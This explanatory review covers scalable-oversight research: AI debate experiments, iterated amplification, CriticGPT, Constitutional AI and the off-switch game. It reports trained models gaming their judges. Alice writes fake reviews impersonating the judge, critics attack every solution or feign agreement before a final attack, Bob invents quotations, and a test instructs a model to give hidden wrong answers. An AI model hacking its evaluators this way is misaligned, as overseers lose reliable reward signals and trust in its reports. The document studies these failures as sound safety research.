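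The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Plain accuracy can be misleading. If 60% of solutions were right, a judge that accepted everything would be 60% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.375. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see how often it had checked the work instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

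| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked the work: baseline → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

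Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked the work less often once it had a critic. Every model in the study was better at checking than at solving, including those in the pairings where debate failed, so checking being easier than solving is not enough for debate to help.

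Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for it. The size of the effect is less certain, since the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. Five pairings are also too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the judge's willingness to check, because in the two pairings where the critic had no advantage, the judge was also less willing to check. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them at least 94% of the time.

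The 2018 proposal had a human judge, and people may respond to debates differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with around 50% after consultancy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

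A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor source of rewards. How poor depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that a debater could learn. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives some reason to expect a pattern. The study coded written explanations from human judges, including 196 about debates in which one side used an argument designed to exploit a bias. The judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. They tended to do better when they relied on physical evidence, though the sample was small and some cases were harder than others. The debaters had not been trained against these judges, and training would push a model towards whichever arguments persuade them.

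### Critics that learned to attack everything

Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, who did train debaters by reinforcement learning. The debaters were copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One copy proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer could reply, and the critic then gave a final response.

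The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was higher than the same model reached without a critic, but lower than it reached when the reward was based on the true answers. The judge got worse over the same period, and in the longer game its agreement with the true answers fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to criticize every solution in strong language, whether or not the mathematics was right. It also learned to write at first that a solution looked correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

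Solutions improved even as the judge deteriorated, probably because this kind of reinforcement learning scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic's shouting cuts a right solution's chance of acceptance from 90% to 20%, and a wrong one's from 50% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still earns more than a wrong one. This protection ends if the shouting works equally well against both.

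The results come from a single random seed, so they show that an improvement is possible but are weak evidence of its typical size. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to solve problems it could already solve in fewer tokens.

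Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study what training would do. Instead of updating a model, they sampled many answers and selected those that the judge liked, a method called best-of-n. If a pool contains N answers, best-of-n picks the one ranked r from the bottom with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of selection instead of 2%. To imitate a debate, they sampled 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had the critic choose critiques that hurt the solution most. The proposer then chose the solution that held up best. In the limit this finds

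maxₐ min_c J(a, c),

where J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c. That is the game of the theorems with one critique, played over a finite list. Even this is expensive, at about 52,500 model calls, or roughly $500, per question.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal helped further on programming and visual logic puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think helped more than any debate. Choosing the best critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. If that held in general, developers could use an untrained critic and leave out the two-player game that the theorems are about.

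But best-of-n is a weak test of that idea, as the Arcadia team acknowledges. It selects from what the model would already write, separately for each question, whereas training can teach a model a trick on one question that it then uses on all the others. The main analysis also covered only 28 questions, and the debaters had no private space for reasoning.

### Google DeepMind's debate runs

The strongest evidence so far is an August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues. In its baseline, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to fool a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge until its accuracy in mathematics fell. The debate runs added Bob, who reads Alice's solution and writes a critique before the judge votes. The rewards are r and 1 − r, as in the toy theorem.

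Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, so training updates a single set of weights. For each problem, the system picks a turn at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. About half of the training therefore goes into Alice's solutions and half into Bob's critiques. Each player can think privately at any length, but the judge and the opponent see only what that player shows them.

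Kenton and colleagues explain that Bob exists only for training. A deployed model would give Alice's first answer, and the developer would discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues his side whether or not it is right. Bob may lie, but the protocol would still work as intended if Alice's first answers became correct.

#### Forty-five per cent of the gap

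On problems outside the training set, peak accuracy was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the true answers as the reward. The true answers give a rough ceiling for what a better judge could achieve. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of what the model lost by learning from a judge.

This percentage is a ratio of two small differences, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If the peak with debate were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the formula would give 23%. The ceiling comes from one training run, the baseline from three, and the debate result from four with slightly different settings. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as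 independent.

The more important difference came after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy fell as training went on, while accuracy with debate stayed near its best. Finding the baseline's peak of 72.63% required the true answers. A developer without them would see only a rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

The researchers also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the right answers. The coefficient declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

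#### A solution that reviews itself

In the baseline, Alice learned to write text impersonating the judge or the absent Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same runs, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One published example is a puzzle about an office. During the day, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types from the top. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 is already done. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or the boss may bring it late in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. Alice followed her solution with a series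 of favourable reviews. One read "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws," while others claimed that the judge found the argument clear, and the judge ruled in her favour.

In the debate runs this behaviour did not take hold, although Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. At their best, Bob's replies matched the theory's ideal. In one case, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, and she answered about 15.86. Bob replied in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers could give that value, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy had only one real root. He was right, since the minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, and the judge ruled against Alice.

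Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate preserved the judge's performance. They tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. So an easier format for the judge doesn't explain the gain on its own.

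Their preliminary runs with a frozen critic also did no better than the baseline, which conflicts with Arcadia's finding that an untrained critic is good enough. One possible reason is that a frozen critic is another fixed target, so Alice can learn over many steps which errors it misses. She can't do that under best-of-n. But the two teams used different models and tasks, and neither result is strong enough to settle this point.

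#### A weaker judge

The researchers then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer work out most answers itself, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for. The baseline collapsed faster than before. One critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice slowed it more. With the rebuttal, the handicapped judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with one critique.

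This is the best evidence in the study that debate can make up for a judge's weakness. It also suggests that answering-time tests may underestimate the value of rebuttals, which made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment or in DeepMind's preliminary runs with the normal judge. The judge's final decisions were more accurate even though Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the question, and Alice answered in bold type and capitals.

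In another test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Early in training Alice complied, occasionally revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because correct answers won more often. The baseline also unlearned the instruction, so the result shows the effect of rewards in general more than the effect of debate. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to train away than a goal the model has already learned.

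#### Bob's word limit

All these debate results depend on restricting what Bob can show the judge. Without a word limit, accuracy collapsed. The researchers concluded that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default. Wells and colleagues had found much the same with other models.

Bob has a structural advantage because he sees Alice's solution before choosing his attack, while she has to prepare for anything he might write. His reward is 1 − r, so he also has no reason to concede. Training with this reward overrode the instruction in one version of his prompt to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early on, but by the end he rarely conceded and behaved the same as with a prompt to argue against Alice.

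The limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, but they could prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. A hundred words are often enough to explain a single bad step in mathematics, but may be too few to explain a flaw in the design of a long experiment.

*RLAC* (2025) limits the critic to naming one specific requirement that it expects the answer to violate, and an external validator checks whether the answer violates it. If the validator is reliable, the critic gains nothing from emphatic language. The method still trains two models against each other, but the validator replaces the judge they would have to persuade, so the method works only where someone can build a reliable validator.

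Debate also makes training slower. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch improved Alice's solutions, so she took longer to reach her peak. Separate models for Alice and Bob might interfere with each other less but would double the memory needed for the weights. A developer would have to weigh these drawbacks against a gain of two percentage points at the peak, or against avoiding a much larger loss if it would otherwise train past the peak without noticing.

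### How much of the theory the trained game contains

DeepMind's game with one critique has the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and a rebuttal adds one more "there exists". Debate reaches PSPACE only if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, and here it is fixed at two or three. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is right, rather than settling a single step to which the players have narrowed the dispute. The theorems were supposed to spare the judge from having to solve the problem, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it may have to do so anyway, because a flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong.

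The experiment is closer to the toy theorem about Alice and Bob, which assumes that each wrong solution can be defeated by some critique, that right solutions survive every critique, and that training reaches an equilibrium. The word limit only partly ensured the second condition, since Bob still occasionally dominated at 150 words.

The researchers tested something like the first condition by freezing Alice and rewarding Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Bob learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was the only task, but learned only slowly to convince the judge. Either the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or the judge tended not to change its verdict. In both cases, a critic that can identify the right answer may still fail to convince the judge.

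To check for equilibrium, the team played Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Both players seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no sign of cycling through the same strategies. This shows that neither was gaining much on the other's recent versions. But equilibrium requires that neither player have a better strategy available, and the test can't rule out one that training never found.

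*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports one attempt to train models in recursive debate. It used small Llama models for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob gives each a probability. Guan and Hou trained Bob to match a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims and rewarded Alice for exposing his errors. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training hardly changed Alice. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and in a sample debate Bob's probabilities were all close to one half.

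Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theorem's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the trees were shallow, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 training rounds. Players this weak might fail at any game that requires breaking an argument into sensible parts. The experiment does show that someone has to teach a model to break arguments up this way before the theorem's rewards can have any effect, and the theorem doesn't include a method for doing so.

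Debate has reached the second grade of influence, a published research experiment, and its connection to the theory is unusually clear. DeepMind's researchers present their game as an implementation of the 2018 proposal, and one of them, Jonah Brown-Cohen, developed several of the later theorems. None of these studies connects debate to the training of a released model, which the third grade would require. The DeepMind team's stated next steps are further research on reducing the tricks in later turns and on tasks without clear answers, where a more powerful model might substitute for the answer key.

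## What became of iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification has copies of one model cooperate with a person, unlike debate, which two of the same researchers proposed in the same year and which helps a judge by setting two models against each other. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents the method as a way to train models on tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system, which no single person can do or judge well.

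### One round of amplification

Call the person H and the model in training X. A round has four steps:

1. H receives a question and, instead of answering it, asks a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H can ask several of these in turn, each to a separate copy.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the original question paired with H's final answer, so it learns to produce alone what H and the copies produced together.

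The next round uses the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help, and X learns to answer those. H can then split slightly harder questions into ones X can already answer, and X learns the harder ones too. If everything goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an enormous team of copies of H, each delegating to others. Each round splits a question only once, because X has already learned to answer the smaller questions, so the team never has to be assembled. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines the answers, and then generates the training data.

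Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way every time, and H can look up where a single shuffle sends a card. H has to work out where the card in position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks a copy of X where that card is after 6 shuffles, and the copy answers 40. H asks another copy where a card in position 40 goes after 6 more, and it answers 22. H then looks up where the last shuffle sends a card in position 22 and finds 9. X trains on this result, learning to answer "9" when given "position 5, 13 shuffles". X learned the 6-shuffle answers earlier from pairs of 3-shuffle answers, which H can work out by looking up single shuffles.

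This was one of five tasks in the 2018 experiments. In another, X had to add up the entries of a table that matched a pattern, and H split the entries in half and added the two subtotals. The halving game from the debate theorems uses the same split, but here no opponent challenges a wrong subtotal.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, using about twice as much computation per question. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas training on the true answers took tens of millions of examples. But H was a hand-written program in every experiment, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. For the transit system, they sketched how a person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks separately.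 Combining those answers requires value judgements, which X would also have to learn from H.

### An induction without a proof

The 2018 paper defines this procedure precisely, but the case for its power rests on an analogy with complexity theory, not a theorem. Suppose H is given a question of the form ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ …, with n variables that can each be 0 or 1. H asks one copy to settle the case where the first variable is 0 and another to settle the case where it is 1. If the variable is marked "there exists", H needs a yes from only one copy, and if it is marked "for all", H needs a yes from both. The copies do the same with the next variable, and after n levels every variable has a value. A team of perfect copies could therefore solve the same PSPACE problems as debate, although H does almost no work. But the team's tree has 2ⁿ endpoints, and the trained X has to answer without building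 it. Complexity theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this for every such question, so X can at best learn to do it for some.

The case for safety is an argument by induction. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, expresses the hope that an AI whose learned parts all come from this process will remain aligned with its user's interests. In the first round the amplified system is just H, who is aligned with H's own interests. It then has to be true in every round that:

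- if X is aligned, H working with copies of X is aligned;
- if H working with copies of X is aligned, a model that learns to imitate them is aligned.

Nobody has proved either statement. Delegation can fail if H overlooks an important part of the question, and imitation can fail on questions unlike those in the training data.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* raises the more basic objection that almost every system is aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter, for example, is aligned with people as long as it can't influence which messages they send or receive. Showing that each round "preserves alignment" is therefore not enough, because the new model needs to be aligned on the new tasks it will do. Mathematical induction proves the same statement for every n, but here the statement to be proved changes from round to round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe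 advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that adds a safeguard: the amplified system inspects the model in training whenever the model's target changes. This could catch a failure, but only if the amplified system is still aligned and capable enough to notice it.

Ordinary mistakes can also accumulate. Splitting a question about 32 or more shuffles all the way down takes five levels and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions. If each question has an independent 1% chance of introducing a new mistake, the final answer is right with probability 0.99³¹, or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers at once.

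More generally, let eₙ be the error rate after n rounds, δ the error that imitation adds in each round, and ρ the factor by which combining answers multiplies existing errors. As long as errors are rare,

eₙ₊₁ ≈ ρeₙ + δ.

If H needs two answers and both must be right, ρ is 2. An imitation error of 0.01% then grows to about 10% in ten rounds. If ρ is 1/2, the error never exceeds 0.02%. H could try to lower ρ by asking three copies the same question and taking the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. The debate theorems deal with this problem by making stability an explicit condition, which the inductive argument for amplification lacks.

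### Assistants that help people evaluate

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, changed the assistants' role to helping a person judge another model's work. In this proposal, called recursive reward modelling, a person first trains a model, A₁, on tasks they can judge alone, using a reward model learned from those judgements. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a more capable model, A₂, which later helps them judge A₃. For example, a person training a model to write fantasy novels would have to read every draft without help. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel.

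Leike and colleagues called this an instance of iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. The change allows A₂ to write a better novel than the person and assistants could, provided they can recognise one. But if the assistants neglect some aspect of the work, A₂ may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. The proposal was a research agenda and did not test the recursion. Its inductive argument was explicitly conditional on something limiting the accumulation of errors and on reward modelling producing aligned agents in the first place. Leike and colleagues considered whether errors would accumulate an important open question.

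Five years later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) described a further difficulty. People need to know which tasks they can trust an assistant with, and a model may understand this better than they do. It could recognise that a task is too hard for its current evaluators and do anything. Leike didn't know how to solve this, but thought even one level of assistance would be very useful.

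OpenAI had tried something close to the full recursion in 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged over 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once. An algorithm cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned from both. Labellers working on the upper levels read only the summaries below. Having them read the whole book would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive.

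The link to the theory is unusually direct. Wu and colleagues wrote that amplification and recursive reward modelling "directly inspired" their approach, and Christiano and Leike managed the team. But a fixed algorithm split the book, so neither a person nor a model had to learn how to divide the task. The team also left out the final step of training one model to summarise a whole book directly.

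More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for "her hand", meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Labellers compared each summary only with the text it summarised, so a labeller one level up could not have noticed the mistake. Every step can therefore look acceptable while the final summary is wrong. Training on the whole tree also worked no better than training on its first branch.

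### From written critiques to CriticGPT

OpenAI's next two projects still used a model to assist human evaluators, but without the recursion. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. For example, when a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, the critique added that the kingdom was in a video game. Labellers who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

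Saunders and colleagues cite amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling for the basic idea of using AI to help human evaluators. They also tested whether a model can explain the flaws it detects, which all three methods require. They compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could write a critique identifying the problem. Larger models improved at both, but critique writing lagged, and they found no clear sign that the gap was narrowing. So a model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to show a person why.

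McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved on to computer code and used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded the changes. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. This partly makes up for the lack of an answer key, though the inserted bugs were quite different from the mistakes that models make naturally.

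Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring mistakes. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same percentage for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques, so it is unclear which comparison produced the figure. CriticGPT invented problems more often than people did. Contractors working with it invented fewer than it did alone, and wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working without it.

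A result more relevant to training comes from ChatGPT data that one person had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT look for problems in these answers, and people then reviewed the ones it flagged. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% figure is based only on answers CriticGPT had flagged. Still, most of these tasks didn't involve code, so some of what the critic had learned carried over to other work.

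Running RLHF with and without CriticGPT and comparing the resulting models would show whether it improves training. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases, which RLHF might exploit. They also described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. People judged the critiques without help from another assistant.

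### What OpenAI did next

In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". If OpenAI had documented that integration for a named model, a descendant of amplification would have reached the third grade of influence. OpenAI's later publications describe a somewhat different use.

Maja Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, later helped train a code reviewer as part of two released models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT "shaped our methods" but was not suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can read an entire code repository and run the code. By October 2025 it was handling all proposed code changes inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in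 response to 52.7% of its comments.

This reviewer helps people after training. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reward for training a model to write code comes from automated checks, which are allowed to raise false alarms and may have extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to avoid false alarms, or programmers will stop using it. They therefore treat code review as a separate task within the model's training, though they also monitor how well the reviewer grades the model's own code. OpenAI has thus documented a descendant of amplification as a skill that released models learned, but not as the source of those models' training signal, which was the purpose of the original proposal.

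In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that feedback from deployment could provide extra training signals for recursive reward modelling. That 2018 term is evidently still in use at OpenAI, but she did not describe a training run that used feedback in this way. Neither the post nor the talk mentions the plan to help RLHF labellers with critics. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI post, describes reward models trained on millions of human preference judgements as the predominant mechanism in RLHF. AI critics may or may not have helped the people who made those judgements.

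The deployed system also has the weakness of amplification that voting can't fix, because the same model generates code and reviews it. Programmers acted on 46% of the comments on code that Codex had generated and 53% of those on human code. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a larger share of the bugs in human code than in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both. The gap could come from differences in the code or in how people respond to comments, but it could also arise if the model tended to miss its own mistakes.

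### Where Constitutional AI came from

The best candidate for amplification's influence on a released model comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, the "constitution", and had AI models apply them. (Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, though it published a very different one in 2026.)

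The method has two stages. In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer against a principle and then rewrite it, and they repeat this four times with principles chosen at random. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, which is RLAIF, an AI model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle. The 182,831 AI comparisons covered only harmlessness, and the researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

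Constitutional AI's supervised stage looks a lot like one round of amplification. Several calls to the model produce a better answer than its first one, and another model is trained to give that answer directly. The second stage also has a precedent, because Christiano and colleagues had suggested using the amplified system to define a reward. Dario Amodei is a coauthor of the amplification, debate and Constitutional AI papers, and Bai and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions. The first motivation Bai and colleagues list is to study how AI can help supervise other AI.

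But much of the original procedure is missing. Nobody splits a question into smaller ones, no person coordinates the copies, and the improved model isn't used to produce better answers for another round. Even the critiques may not have mattered much. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewritten answer, it made no noticeable difference for large models. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. This suggests that breaking up the work was not what made the method succeed, though a direct rewrite is still a second attempt, so it could count as amplification in a very loose sense.

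Bai and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as an extension of RLHF. They cite the amplification paper once, alongside debate, as one of several "specific proposals" for scaling supervision. They compare their supervised stage to earlier work on self-critique, including that of Saunders and colleagues, and write that the second stage mimics RLHF. They also had practical reasons for the method. Human feedback took tens of thousands of labels, and the team had to collect new ones whenever it changed the objective. Its crowdworkers had also rewarded evasive answers, so the previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. A written list of principles was easier to change and for outsiders to understand.

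Constitutional AI inherited no guarantee from amplification because amplification had none. Bai and colleagues wrote that scaling supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the system it supervises, and if the supervisor stays aligned. These conditions play much the same role as the unproved steps in Christiano's induction. The experiments did not test them over repeated rounds. Even within one round, models trained too much became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

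The method's roots in RLHF are better documented than its link to amplification. By 2022 large language models could already pick the better of two answers well over 90% of the time on an earlier set of Anthropic's test comparisons, so a team paying for human labels had good reason to try replacing them even if it had never heard of amplification. The 2018 proposal may well have influenced Anthropic's interest in AI supervision, given who worked there. But the method's features can all be explained without it, and Bai and colleagues don't attribute any design choice to it.

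## Did cooperative inverse reinforcement learning change preference training?

Debate and amplification are meant to help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) addresses a different problem, which is that people can't write down exactly what they want, so a machine has to learn it. RLHF addresses this problem too, and OpenAI and Anthropic adopted it in the years after CIRL appeared, but that doesn't show that CIRL led them to adopt it.

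### A game with a hidden reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) saw two flaws in giving a robot the inferred reward. A robot that watches people get coffee in the morning may learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to help them get it. The method also assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare supplies are.

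CIRL makes this a game between a person and a robot, which consists of:

- a set of states s that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the person, a_H, and another for the robot, a_R;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor for later rewards.

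The parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates those probabilities based on what the person does. Because they share the same reward, both benefit when the person teaches the robot about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see everything. In this reduction, a hypothetical coordinator who doesn't know θ gives both players their instructions in advance, including what the person should do for each possible θ. The coordinator has to keep track of only the state of the world and θ, which makes the problem much easier than a general game in which each player has private information. The robot can also play optimally using only the current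 state and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

The easier problem is still hard, because the coordinator has to choose an instruction for every θ. With 10 possible actions and 20 values of θ, there are 10²⁰ sets of instructions for the person at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and also allowed for people who aren't perfectly rational. But the reduction still assumes that the players can agree on a plan beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program the person.

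Their other main result is that demonstrating a task well can be a bad way to teach it. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert demonstrator makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 in the demonstration and gains about 4 from what the robot makes. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but an expert would do it only when θ is exactly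 0.5.

### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, contains the best-known result about these games, which concerns shutdown. In it, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

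Suppose the person knows U and chooses rationally. They allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if it is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

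For example, suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action if it is harmful. The robot therefore defers, even though the action is probably good.

Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

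6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

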